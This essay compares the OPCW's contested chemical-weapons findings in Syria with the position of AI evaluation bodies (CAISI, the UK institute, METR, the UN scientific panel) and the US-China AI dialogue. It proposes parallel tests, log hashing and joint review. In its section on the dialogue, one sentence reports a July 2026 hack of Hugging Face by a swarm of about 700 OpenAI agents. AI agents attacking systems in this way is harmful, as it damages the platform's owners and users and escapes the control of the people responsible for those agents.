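Russia voted with the rest of the Security Council to create the OPCW-UN Joint Investigative Mechanism (JIM) in August 2015. By late October 2017, the JIM had attributed four chemical attacks to the Syrian government and two to Islamic State. Russia vetoed the renewal of the JIM's mandate on 24 October, two days before the JIM reported on the Khan Shaykhun attack, and twice more in November. Russia had some fair complaints about the investigation, such as the lack of a site visit. It also proposed a renewal that would have required the investigators to revisit their conclusions, but few Council members supported it.

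Britain and its allies then took the matter to the OPCW, where no state has a veto. At a special session in June 2018, member states voted 82 to 24 to have the Secretariat identify those responsible for chemical attacks in Syria, and the Secretariat set up the IIT to do this. Because abstentions did not count, the resolution needed only 71 votes, and 82 of the 193 member states could create an investigation that Russia opposed. The same rule had allowed 48 states to dismiss Bustani.

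Russia's legal objection was that an international organisation has only the powers that states have given it, and that the Convention does not give the OPCW the power to name culprits. Adding that power would require an amendment, which a single vote against can block. In Russia's view, the majority had amended the Convention while calling the change a decision. Russia also argued that only the Security Council may determine who is responsible for a chemical attack.

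Supporters replied that the Convention requires the Conference to promote the treaty's object and purpose, which includes ending the use of chemical weapons. They could also point to its annex on verification, which requires investigators of an alleged attack to report any information that might help identify the origin of the weapons. The 2018 decision uses similar language. The IIT also does not punish anyone, and the Security Council remains free to ignore its findings.

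The reply is probably the stronger argument, but it supports some of the IIT's work better than the rest. The "origin" of a weapon clearly includes the stockpile it came from, but it is less clear that it includes the pilot who dropped it. Member states could have asked the International Court of Justice for an advisory opinion, with the UN General Assembly's permission, but they did not. That November, Russia instead opposed the budget that would fund the new team, and lost by 99 votes to 27.

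Russia has used the legal dispute over the IIT's mandate as a reason not to discuss whether a cylinder fell from a helicopter, although the mandate has no bearing on that question. States that create an AI inspectorate could avoid this by writing the power to name those responsible into its founding agreement, before anyone knows who the first culprit will be. They could also let an inquiry under way continue until it reports, even if its mandate lapses.

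### Four men in a car park

On 13 April 2018, the day after the OPCW reported on the Salisbury poisoning, Dutch intelligence stopped four officers of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence service, in a hotel car park beside the OPCW's headquarters. The boot of their hired car held an antenna and computers for breaking into Wi-Fi networks. The men had diplomatic passports, so the Netherlands expelled them, and it published the details that October. They had also bought train tickets to Switzerland and looked up the Spiez laboratory, which had analysed samples for the OPCW. Russia called the visit routine.

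Lavrov quoted the laboratory's confidential results the next day. Nobody has shown publicly how Moscow got them, and the Dutch had already taken the team's equipment, so the two events may not be connected.

A state that breaks into an inspectorate's network can read the inspectors' questions in advance, publish only the documents that suit it, or alter a document before leaking it. Depositing hashes of drafts and logs with a neutral party would expose an alteration, but not a selective leak. If someone copies an institute's test tasks, the institute should announce the theft and stop using the tasks.

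### CAISI, the UK institute and private evaluators

The US Commerce Department set up the AI Safety Institute within NIST in late 2023, without an act of Congress. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it CAISI and said that innovators would "no longer be limited by these standards". Its new duties included assessing the AI systems of the United States and its adversaries, and guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments. In 2026 its name changed again, to CAISSI.

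Renaming an institute does not affect its benchmarks, but a Secretary who can change its purpose can also change which models it tests. Its duty to defend American technology abroad is a more serious problem, because the same office compares Chinese models with American ones and promotes the interests of the companies that make the American ones. It may do both honestly, but a buyer in Brazil cannot tell from the office's structure whether it does.

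A fixed term would protect CAISI's head only if the law also limited the grounds for dismissal. The commissioner of the US Bureau of Labor Statistics has a four-year term by law, but President Trump dismissed Erika McEntarfer from the post on 1 August 2025, hours after the bureau reported weak hiring and cut its earlier job estimates by 258,000. He claimed without evidence that the figures were rigged. The bureau's methods were public, and it had made large revisions before.

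The UK's AI Security Institute has a similar position within the British government's science department. It also started in 2023 with "safety" in its name and dropped the word in 2025. Britain has fewer leading AI companies to protect, though Google DeepMind is based in London. The government wants investment from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic and has signed partnership agreements with all three, while its institute tests their models. China would also object that Britain is one of America's closest intelligence partners.

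Private evaluators are more independent of governments than state bodies are, but they tend to rely more on developers. METR has avoided taking payment from developers for its evaluations, but it still needs their permission to test unreleased models. When it reported on OpenAI's GPT-5 in August 2025, it disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the text. The disclosure was unusually frank, and it gave readers a reason to infer less from the report's omissions.

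| Form of control | CAISI | UK institute | Private evaluators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replacing the head | Commerce Department | Science department | Their own boards |
| Money | US government | UK government | Donors or clients, including developers |
| Access to closed models | Developers | Developers | Developers |
| Access to open-weight models | Anyone with the hardware | Anyone with the hardware | Anyone with the hardware |
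| Stopping a test | Officials, or a developer that withdraws access | The same | A developer that withdraws access, or a funder |
| Publication | Officials | Officials | The evaluator, within its contract |

Even a scrupulously fair institute would find it easier to publish unfavorable findings about Chinese models than about American ones, because access to them differs. The most capable Chinese models usually have open weights, while the most capable American ones are closed. CAISI can therefore test GLM-5.3 without Z.ai's cooperation, but it needs a company's cooperation to test an unreleased American model properly.

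### What selective publication does

Suppose an institute tests 20 American and 20 Chinese models and identifies all the dangerous ones, eight from each country. Officials then hold back six of the American findings, so the public reads about eight dangerous Chinese models and two dangerous American ones. All ten published findings are true, and an outsider who repeated the tests would confirm them, but together they give the false impression that Chinese models are four times as likely to be dangerous.

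Selective publication also makes the absence of a warning almost uninformative. Of the eighteen American models that received no public warning, six are dangerous, so someone who hears nothing about a particular American model should lower her estimate that it is dangerous from 40% to only 33%. If the institute published everything, she could lower it to zero.

There is no evidence that CAISI has suppressed a finding, although it has stopped publishing its research. But its example shows that a lack of independence does the most harm to comparisons between countries and to reassurance about the evaluator's own country. It matters least for a specific, alarming result about a model that anyone can download. Governments could limit the harm by announcing the publication date before testing starts and by selecting models automatically, such as every new model above a certain score on a public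 benchmark, so that a missing report would be easy to notice.

A warning from CAISI about an American model, or from a Chinese state laboratory about a Chinese one, would deserve extra trust because national bias could hardly explain it. The Iraq Survey Group's report deserved extra trust for the same reason.

### The UN's scientific panel

The United Nations has tried to create a body independent of any one government. In August 2025 the General Assembly agreed to establish the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, whose 40 experts serve three-year terms in a personal capacity. No country can have more than two members. The Secretary-General chose candidates from more than 2,600 applications to an open call, and the Assembly voted on the whole list.

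In February 2026 the UN General Assembly approved the list of proposed members for the AI panel by 117 votes to 2. The United States and Paraguay voted against, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. The American delegate called the panel an "overreach" and said the UN should not dictate how countries govern AI. The delegate was objecting to the UN's role rather than to the competence of the members, who included two American academics.

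*The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, a Council on Foreign Relations analysis, reports that developing countries wanted governments to have some way to guide the panel, while richer countries opposed this. Tony Oweke, who wrote the analysis, represented the developing countries in those negotiations. He reports much wider agreement on keeping technology companies at a distance, yet four of the panel's 40 members have their main jobs at big American technology firms.

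The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published its first report on 1 July 2026. Its central warning, according to the panel's *Preliminary Report* page, is that "current safeguards cannot keep pace" with AI's growing capabilities. The report also describes a dilemma for policymakers, who need evidence to act, but by the time the evidence is clear, it may be too late. The next annual report is due for a UN meeting in May 2027.

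The panel's job is to summarise existing research, so it does not test models or inspect companies. If the US and Chinese governments disagreed about what a model could do, the panel could explain what published studies had found, but it would depend on the national institutes and companies that produced those studies. It can issue short briefs between annual reports, which would be soon enough to help in a dispute. Oweke notes that these briefs receive less scientific scrutiny.

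The panel's own independence came into question in September 2026. In *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties*, Ahmed (2026) reported that the panel had close ties to donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic, and that the UN had acknowledged "conflicts" of interest. Sharing a donor with an AI company is a weaker connection than receiving a salary from one, and it does not clearly create bias in one direction, because some investors in AI companies also fund research into AI's dangers. The UN's acknowledgement shows that someone had a reason to be biased, but it does not show that any passage in the report was biased.

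To judge the UN panel's independence, readers would need to know what ties each member had, what each member drafted, and whether someone without such ties checked it. The founding resolution left much of this open. Oweke writes that governments adopted a vague text because they could not agree on detailed principles. In the IPCC, by contrast, a meeting of all member states sets the rules on conflicts of interest. The UN panel could publish each member's income and funders alongside a list of who wrote which section. Four members from technology firms would cause less concern if readers could see that none of them had written the assessment of their employers' safeguards.

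Under the IPCC's arrangement, assessments take six or seven years and governments approve the summaries. Such a process would be far too slow for assessing a model that its developer may replace within months.

### Neutral bodies, joint teams and parallel tests

Rival states could establish the facts about each other's AI by handing the job to a neutral international body, sending joint teams, or running the same tests separately and comparing results.

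A neutral body suits the many countries that have no laboratory of their own. But it needs a home, a budget and a head, and Bustani's case shows how a large contributor can use those to put pressure on it. AI may also end up with two supposedly neutral bodies, one close to the US and one close to China, which would be little better than two national institutes. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Wyckoff, 2026) notes that China wants to build an alternative institutional structure, while participants in the discussion it summarises broadly agreed on the need for independent evaluation beyond government institutes.

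Joint teams make it harder for either side to invent findings, because both see the same evidence at the same time. Argentina and Brazil, which had both run secret nuclear programmes, set up a joint inspectorate in 1991 that still operates. Each country's inspectors visit the other's plants, and the IAEA also inspects the plants and reaches its own conclusions. It helped greatly that both governments wanted the rivalry to end.

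The Korean armistice of 1953 relied on a less successful arrangement, a supervisory commission of four countries, two chosen by each side. Sweden and Switzerland often disagreed with Poland and Czechoslovakia, neither pair could outvote the other, and inspections in the South ended in 1956. Joint AI teams would also face UNSCOM's problem, because each company would be admitting people from a rival state. The teams would work best at a neutral site with a copy of the model, under a rule that each side can publish its own account if they disagree.

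Parallel tests require the least trust, and the United States and the Soviet Union once used them to deal with a technical quarrel. A treaty signed in 1974 limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons. The Reagan administration repeatedly accused Moscow of probable violations, based largely on seismic signals. Seismologists relate a signal's magnitude *m* to the explosion's yield *Y* in kilotons with a formula of the form

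m = a + b log₁₀ Y,

but the constants depend on the rock. Hot rock under the American test site in Nevada absorbs more of the signal than the old, cold rock under the Soviet site at Semipalatinsk. Commonly used values are 3.92 and 0.81 for Nevada, and 4.45 and 0.75 for Semipalatinsk. A magnitude of 6.1 would therefore mean about 490 kilotons in Nevada but only about 160 at Semipalatinsk. American officials did correct for the difference, but many seismologists thought the correction was too small.

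In August and September 1988, the United States and the Soviet Union each let the other's scientists measure a nuclear explosion at its own test site. Both sides could then check their distant readings against measurements taken close to the blast. Two years later, they brought the 1974 Threshold Test Ban Treaty into force with much stronger verification rules.

AI institutes could copy the calibration. An American and a Chinese institute could each run the same 200 tasks on the same three open-weight models, one American, one Chinese and one from elsewhere. They would exchange hashes of their scores before revealing them, so that neither could adjust its result to match the other's. If a model solves about half the tasks, each score has a standard error of about 3.5 percentage points, and the difference between two scores has one of about 5. A gap of more than about 10 points would suggest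 that the set-ups differed. The institutes could resolve this before any result was in dispute, so that if they later disagreed about a new model, both would already have checked the set-ups.

This would be a sensible first step for open-weight models because neither government would have to admit anyone. It would not help with closed models, which would need either joint teams or a neutral evaluator.

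### The US-China AI dialogue

Washington and Beijing now have an official forum where they could arrange such tests. The Asia Society Center for China Analysis' *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* warns that mistrust over access and verification could hinder the forum, but suggests that bureaucratic capacity may be the more immediate obstacle because so many agencies with overlapping mandates are involved.

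The first US-China dialogue on AI took place in New York in September 2026, as part of trade talks. Vice-Premier He Lifeng and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, both economic officials, led the session, according to 华尔街见闻's *商务部：中美双方就人工智能进行了首次对话*. China's commerce ministry places it within the two countries' trade consultation mechanism, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). So a row over tariffs could interrupt a discussion of a model's dangers, or one side could trade a technical concession for a commercial one.

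Days later Trump and Xi Jinping met in Washington. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes the White House as saying that the dialogue would "exchange views on risks and benefits" and that the two countries would set up a channel for incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) prints both governments' statements, which are almost identical except that the White House wrote of "super intelligence" and Beijing of "AI". This may be harmless, since the White House uses its term as a new name for AI. But if an ordinary chatbot helped a criminal shut down a hospital, an official who didn't want to report it could use the wording as an excuse.

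EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) points out that neither government has said who would staff the channel, what would count as an incident, or what should happen after an alert. In *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026), Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University says that agreed contacts and a way of classifying incidents would help clarify facts early in a crisis. Earlier hotlines have a poor record. Lim and Kok report that American officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts in 1999 after US aircraft bombed China's embassy in Belgrade. In February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart after the US shot down a Chinese balloon.

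Bessent raised expectations before the next summit, in Shenzhen, by saying on 10 November that the dialogue would cover how each side tests advanced models, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). That would have been the most useful agenda item for settling a disputed finding.

Trump and Xi met for an hour on 19 November. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) describes warm gestures and an unresolved argument over AI chips. The next day Bessent said the leaders had agreed that no major military operation should start without human involvement, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Xi and President Biden had made a similar commitment in 2024, but only about nuclear weapons. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump,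 calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports a broader and vaguer call from Xi for coordination to keep AI "under human control". Neither government appears to have defined the guardrails reported in BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), or to have published an account of a separate dialogue session in November or any testing methods the two sides exchanged.

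Nothing made public from September or November includes a way to settle disputed facts. The channel lets one government tell the other that something has happened, but if the other denies it, neither text provides for samples, logs, inspectors or an agreed laboratory. The military commitment has the same gap. After a strike, a government could say that an officer had approved the target, and its rival could not check whether the officer had considered the decision or had only two seconds to make it.

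The most important evidence may also belong to a company. In July 2026 a swarm of about 700 OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face, an American platform for sharing AI models. If the target had been a Chinese company, Beijing would have wanted to know whether the US government had ordered the attack. Answering that would have required OpenAI's records, but Lim and Kok report that the proposed alert system has no role for companies.

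Even a small addition would help. Each government could promise that when it receives an alert, it will order the company concerned to preserve its logs and send the other government a hash of them within a day. The logs could stay private while diplomats talked. If the dispute continued, two specialists from each country and one from a third could read them at a neutral site, using methods like those in the Safe AI Forum's paper. The idea should be familiar in Beijing, since a Chinese expert quoted in the newsletter aisafetychina has proposed technical exchanges on evaluation and joint or parallel exercises. The two governments could rehearse the procedure on the Hugging Face attack before they need it for an attack that crosses from one country to the other.

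## Whether good procedure changes what governments and the public accept

Hashes, outside reviewers and rehearsals take time and money, and governments will fund these measures only if they expect them to make a difference. The evidence on whether they do comes from votes, which show what governments were willing to do about earlier findings, and from experiments on what ordinary readers believe. Since the fall of Assad, Syria's archives and weapons stores have also begun to show whether the OPCW's inspectors were right.

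### Alliances and evidence in the OPCW votes

In April 2020 the IIT reported reasonable grounds to believe that the Syrian air force had attacked the town of Ltamenah in March 2017, twice with sarin and once with chlorine. The OPCW's Executive Council gave Syria 90 days to declare its remaining weapons and the sites used to prepare the attacks. Syria did neither, and in April 2021 the member states suspended its voting rights.

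| Decision on Syria | For | Against | Abstained | Support among yes and no votes | Support counting abstentions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2020, Council: the 90-day deadline | 29 | 3 | 9 | 91% | 71% |
| April 2021, Conference: suspension | 87 | 15 | 34 | 85% | 64% |
| November 2023, Conference: limits on chemical exports to Syria | 69 | 10 | 45 | 87% | 56% |

Much of the 2021 vote followed alliances. The roll call in the OPCW's *Report of the Twenty-Fifth Session of the Conference of the States Parties* (2021) shows that all 30 NATO members voted for suspension and all six members of the Collective Security Treaty Organization, Russia's military alliance, voted against. Those 36 governments would probably have voted the same way whatever the IIT had written.

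The votes of the other 100 states are more informative, although many of these states also have close ties to one side. Of the 100, 57 voted for suspension, 9 voted against and 34 abstained. The BRICS countries split, with Brazil voting for suspension, India and South Africa abstaining, and Russia and China voting against. The six Gulf monarchies also split, with four voting in favour and Oman and the United Arab Emirates abstaining.

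*Sanctioning Syria*, an analysis on the disarmament blog The Trench, compares the 2021 vote with the 2018 vote that created the IIT. Among states that voted or abstained both times, 17 moved towards Syria's accusers and 7 moved away. Botswana and the Philippines switched from no to yes, and no state switched from yes to no. If each of the 24 had been equally likely to move either way, a split at least this uneven would occur about 6% of the time. The 2021 proposal was also harsher, since it punished a state instead of starting an inquiry, so more abstentions would have been unsurprising.

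The IIT had published two reports between the votes, and they may have persuaded some of these governments. But six of the 17 were Latin American states that may have consulted one another, and Brazil had meanwhile elected a president who wanted closer ties with Washington. Politics doesn't explain every change. Argentina went from abstaining to voting yes even though its new government was further to the left than the last one. The Emirates and Bahrain both resumed work at their embassies in Damascus in late 2018, but the Emirates then went from yes to abstaining, while Bahrain went from abstaining to yes.

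The Trench overstates the result when it claims a majority for suspension in every region. African states cast 11 votes in favour and 1 against, with 16 abstentions. Asian states cast 16 in favour and 9 against, also with 16 abstentions. If all 34 abstainers had voted no, the proposal would have fallen four votes short of two-thirds.

Abstaining did not necessarily mean rejecting the finding. Twenty of the 34 abstainers had voted in December 2020 for the OPCW's budget, which included money for the IIT, whereas none of the 15 states that opposed suspension had. The budget covered many other things, but this suggests that many abstainers accepted the investigators' work and disliked the punishment. Mexico is a likely example. It backed the Council's 2020 deadline and then abstained on suspension, according to FDD's *OPCW Member States Hold Syria Accountable for Chemical Weapons Use* (2021),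 a brief from a hawkish American think tank. Mexico's ambassador was also chairing the session, which alone may explain the abstention. India (2021) began the statement explaining its abstention by opposing any use of chemical weapons by anyone.

The later votes matched the evidence less closely. The IIT published its report on Douma in January 2023, but that November's decision, as Newsday reports, won 69 votes, 18 fewer than the suspension. By then the Arab League had readmitted Syria. The new decision also asked governments to restrict their own companies' exports, which burdens them more than taking away another country's vote.

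In July 2026 the Council restored Syria's rights by consensus. Abdulghany points out in *The Restoration of Syria's Institutional Rights* that Syria had not met the condition set in 2021, because 19 of the 26 questions about its declaration remained unresolved. The Council could restore the rights anyway because the member states had decided in November 2025 to let it take progress into account.

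### What experiments on trust have found

Experiments can separate the effects of procedure from those of politics because researchers randomly assign what each participant reads. Hardly any of these experiments concern weapons, so the results below come mostly from health, the environment and official statistics.

Stating uncertainty seems to do little harm to public trust. Anne Marthe van der Bles and colleagues (2020) ran five experiments with 5,780 people, one of them on the BBC News website, on topics such as immigration and global warming. Some readers saw only a figure, and others were also told how uncertain it was. The second group noticed the uncertainty, but their trust in the number and its source fell only slightly, and mostly when the uncertainty was given in words instead of as a numerical range. This modestly supports giving a margin of error alongside a phrase like "reasonable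 grounds".

Openness can increase trust but make people less willing to act. Michael Bang Petersen and colleagues (2021) showed more than 13,000 Danes and Americans different descriptions of a COVID-19 vaccine. Openness about its drawbacks made people less willing to take it but preserved their trust in the health authorities. Vague reassurance did not make people more willing, and it lowered trust and encouraged conspiracy theories. In Britain, John Kerr and colleagues (2022) found that readers rated a balanced text about nuclear power as more trustworthy than a persuasive one, but the persuasive text produced more support for nuclear power. An evaluator who wants a government to act on a warning will sometimes be tempted to leave out the doubts.

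Disagreement among experts is more damaging than a margin of error. In a survey experiment with about 1,000 Americans, Michaël Aklin and Johannes Urpelainen (2014) found that even a small share of dissenting scientists reduced support for environmental regulation. A review by Abel Gustafson and Ronald Rice (2020) found that reports of conflict between experts tended to have negative effects, while technical uncertainty such as an error range usually had neutral or positive ones. But these experiments compared open disagreement with agreement, not with dissent that leaks. To test what happened over Douma, researchers would need a group who first read a unanimous report and later learn of the dissent from a hostile government.

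Disclosing a conflict of interest lowers trust even in good work. Aaron Kesselheim and colleagues (2012) sent 503 American doctors summaries of invented drug trials, and 269 replied. When a summary disclosed industry funding, the odds that a doctor would call the trial rigorous fell by about 37%, and the drop was similar for strong and weak trials. But the odds that a doctor would be willing to prescribe the drug were about three times as high after a very rigorous trial as after a middling one. So procedure influences readers who know how to judge it, which matters because experts advise undecided governments.

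Tom Rosman and colleagues (2022) tested whether open data and materials make up for a distrusted funder, using a survey of 504 people and an experiment with 588 in Germany. Openness raised trust somewhat, though inconsistently in the experiment, but did not offset the distrust that private funding caused. CAISI could publish every log and still be distrusted by readers who object to its place in the Commerce Department.

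Almost all of this research measures whether trust goes up, not whether readers get better at telling sound findings from faulty ones. Kesselheim's experiment is more useful than most because it also varied the quality of the evidence.

### State disinformation, and the missing AI experiment

Researchers know much more about what Russian media published on chemical weapons than about its effect. Gordon Ramsay and Sam Robertshaw (2019), at King's College London, counted 138 explanations of the Skripal poisoning, many of them contradictory, in 735 RT and Sputnik articles over four weeks. In October 2018, the Levada Center, an independent Russian pollster, asked Russians who was responsible. Only 3% named Russian intelligence, 28% named the British, and 56% said it could have been anyone. So many rival explanations would be expected to produce that last answer, but the poll can't show that they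 did, because many Russians would have doubted the British account anyway.

The best experimental evidence concerns opinions about foreign policy. Erin Baggott Carter and Brett Carter (2021) found that Americans shown material from RT became 10 to 20 percentage points more likely to support the United States giving up its role as a cooperative global leader. Telling people that the Russian government paid for RT did not remove the effect. Such opinions are probably easier to change than beliefs about whether a laboratory found sarin. No published experiment seems to have tested whether Russian claims about Douma or Khan Shaykhun changed anyone's belief in the OPCW's findings.

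No one seems to have tested how people judge an AI evaluation after a government denies it. In a cheap experiment, researchers could write one sound report about a dangerous model and one with a flaw that is visible in its logs, show each with and without the logs, and follow all four versions with the same denial. Publishing logs works if it raises belief in the sound report and lowers belief in the flawed one. The researchers would need about 1,560 people for each version, or 6,200 in all, to have an 80% chance of detecting a change in belief from 50% to 55%. They should run the experiment separately with officials and technical advisers, who may react differently from the public.

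### Kafr Zeita with the archives open

Assad fell in December 2024, and the new government let the OPCW in. The IIT's January 2026 report on the chlorine attack at Kafr Zeita was the first attribution to benefit. The OPCW writes that Syria had never before cooperated with an IIT investigation, and that this time it gave the team full access to the country and original documents. The team reviewed more than 15,600 files and 53 witness statements. It concluded that the helicopter used in the attack had flown from Hama airbase under the control of the Tiger Forces, an elite government unit, though the published version blacks out the commander's name.

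The OPCW had held the physical evidence, the remains of the cylinder, since April 2017. The IIT had laboratories look for several independent traces of chlorine, including zinc missing from the brass valve, a chemical marker in the paint and a gradient of chloride along the metal. It used the results to test whether someone had staged the scene. It also looked for concrete evidence supporting Assad's version and found none.

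This is encouraging but not a stringent test of the IIT's earlier work. The team had not previously named a culprit at Kafr Zeita, so evidence gathered with access could not contradict an earlier attribution. It chose the incident partly because plenty of apparently reliable information already existed, and it began investigating nine months before Assad fell. A harder test would be to check an attribution the IIT made without access, such as Ltamenah, against Syria's flight records. OPCW's *Progress in the Implementation of Decision C-SS-4/DEC.3* (2026) notes that the Secretariat has asked Damascus for these, along with military logs and daily reports.

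### The undeclared weapons

The discoveries of 2026 are a better test because the inspectors had committed themselves in advance. Since 2014 they had maintained that Syria's declaration was inaccurate and incomplete. The Assad government denied this, but the discoveries showed that the inspectors were right on this point. OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026) reports that a team deployed in May found dozens of undeclared bombs and rockets at sites near the northern coast and in central Syria. Samples from buried barrels had already revealed two chemical warfare agents. In June, Syria amended its declaration to add a production facility, two storage sites, empty munitions and a chemical used to make nerve agents.

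The weapons also bear on findings about particular attacks, but less directly:

| Earlier finding | What has emerged since | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Syria's declaration was incomplete | Undeclared munitions, sites and chemicals | Confirms it |
| Syrian aircraft dropped sarin on Ltamenah in 2017 | Bombs of the same type | Shows that such bombs remained in Syria, not who dropped one |
| The Syrian government was responsible for the sarin at Khan Shaykhun | Bombs of the same type | The same |
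| Rockets carried sarin into Ghouta, near Damascus, in 2013 | Rockets of the same type | Supports the case against the government, without identifying who fired them |
| A helicopter dropped chlorine cylinders on Douma in 2018 | Medical staff withdrew testimony; no published physical evidence | Little |

Abdulghany, in *How Did Assad Deceive the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons?*, writes that the teams also recovered hexamine, a stabiliser that investigators had linked to Syrian sarin, and ingredients for sarin itself. Hexamine has ordinary uses, including in explosives, so it proves little alone, but an innocent explanation is less plausible when it is found with sarin ingredients and mixing equipment. He goes too far in writing that the OPCW confirmed a "deliberate fraud". The weapons show that the declaration was false, but showing who knew will require documents or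 testimony.

Russia has not changed its position. In June its delegate told the Security Council that the OPCW had long ago compromised itself, according to the United Nations' *‘Momentous Discovery’ Marks ‘Major Leap Forward’ in Accountability for Syria’s Chemical Weapons*. In September, according to an automatic transcript of the UN Security Council, Russia praised the new government's cooperation and welcomed the return of Syria's rights, but still doubted that the weapons had belonged to Assad's forces, because armed groups had held much of the country. It is fair to ask whether the weapons at each site belonged to an armed group, but that is a weak explanation for the aerial bombs, since a group without aircraft would have little use for them.

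### What the new access leaves open at Douma

Douma involved industrial cylinders and chlorine, so a store of sarin bombs provides almost no evidence about what happened there. Nothing published since Assad fell shows whose helicopter flew over the town, how the cylinders ended up where they did, why so few victims escaped, or who supplied the concrete sample that Russia's ambassador asked about. No Syrian archive could settle whether OPCW managers were right to leave the German toxicologists out of the final report.

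The inspectors were right about the declaration, which is a reason to trust the organisation somewhat more in general, but it does not show that the organisation was right about Douma. Different staff worked on Douma, using different evidence to answer a different question, and the dissenters' complaints concerned that evidence.

Some of the missing evidence may never turn up. Israel bombed Syrian chemical weapons sites after Assad's fall. *New Chemical Weapons Cache Uncovered in Syria* (Flatoff, 2026) reports that Syria's ambassador to the OPCW, Mohamad Katoub, doubts a fully accurate declaration will ever be possible. Seventy-five undeclared cylinders also disappeared from a site near Aleppo that the new authorities had reported to the inspectors. The OPCW has not said what the cylinders contained, and the Syrian army is investigating.

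### The new government's interests

Syria's new rulers have reasons to blame the old ones. President Ahmed al-Sharaa led a rebel group that fought Assad, and Assad's government routinely accused rebels of staging chemical attacks, though a different group held Douma. Cooperation also brings rewards. i24NEWS's *OPCW restores Syria's voting rights at chemical weapons watchdog* (2026) reports that the OPCW restored those rights a day after President Trump said he would remove Syria from the US list of terrorism sponsors.

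The inspectors should check evidence from Syria's new government as carefully as they once checked Assad's. The munitions are fairly easy to test. The new government had controlled the sites for 17 months before the May discovery, long enough to move things, but it could not have altered the fragments that the OPCW already held from the 2017 attacks. If the stored bombs match those fragments in welds, dimensions and metal, they are unlikely to have been planted.

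Documents are easier to forge. In March 2026 the OPCW received three sealed boxes with more than 7,500 pages, scanned them and returned the originals. A scan preserves the words but not the ink or the paper, so a critic could say that no neutral party can examine the originals. The OPCW could answer that criticism by keeping a random sample of the originals for forensic tests and publishing hashes of all the scans.

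Destroying weapons creates a similar problem, because nobody can re-examine a bomb once it is gone. By September inspectors had verified the destruction of 42 aerial bombs. Getting rid of them protects Syrians, and the OPCW says its plans for faster destruction will preserve evidence. It needs serial numbers, measurements and metal samples from each bomb before the bomb is destroyed.

Some of the government's disclosures go against its own interests. It admitted that the 75 cylinders had vanished, which embarrassed its army, and each site it declares brings more inspections and expense. Such admissions deserve more weight than its accusations against Assad.

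### Few cases, and politics changing with procedure

The findings on Syria, Iraq, Iran and yellow rain are famous because powerful governments disputed them. Historians rarely study findings that everybody accepted, which can hide the benefits of good procedure. Suppose inspectors produce 100 careful findings and 100 careless ones. Governments dispute 10 of the careful findings and 50 of the careless ones, and half of the disputed findings in each group lose acceptance. That leaves 95 careful findings and 75 careless ones still accepted. Someone who studied only the disputed findings would see the same rate of acceptance in both groups and conclude that care made no difference.

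Procedure and politics also tend to change together. The OPCW gained access to Syria because rebels overthrew the government, not because its own methods had improved, and the overthrow changed what other states wanted from Syria. Nobody knows how the 2021 vote would have gone if the OPCW had published the Douma dissents in 2019.

Comparing Marea with Douma comes closer to holding procedure constant. In February 2024 the IIT blamed Islamic State for a 2015 mustard gas attack at Marea, using the same standard of proof that it applies to the Syrian government. No state had a reason to defend Islamic State, and the report provoked no campaign like the one over Douma. In the September 2026 debate, Russia's delegate called the Secretariat's methods wrong, but in the same speech he cited the OPCW's fact-finding on Marea as evidence that extremists had used chemical weapons.
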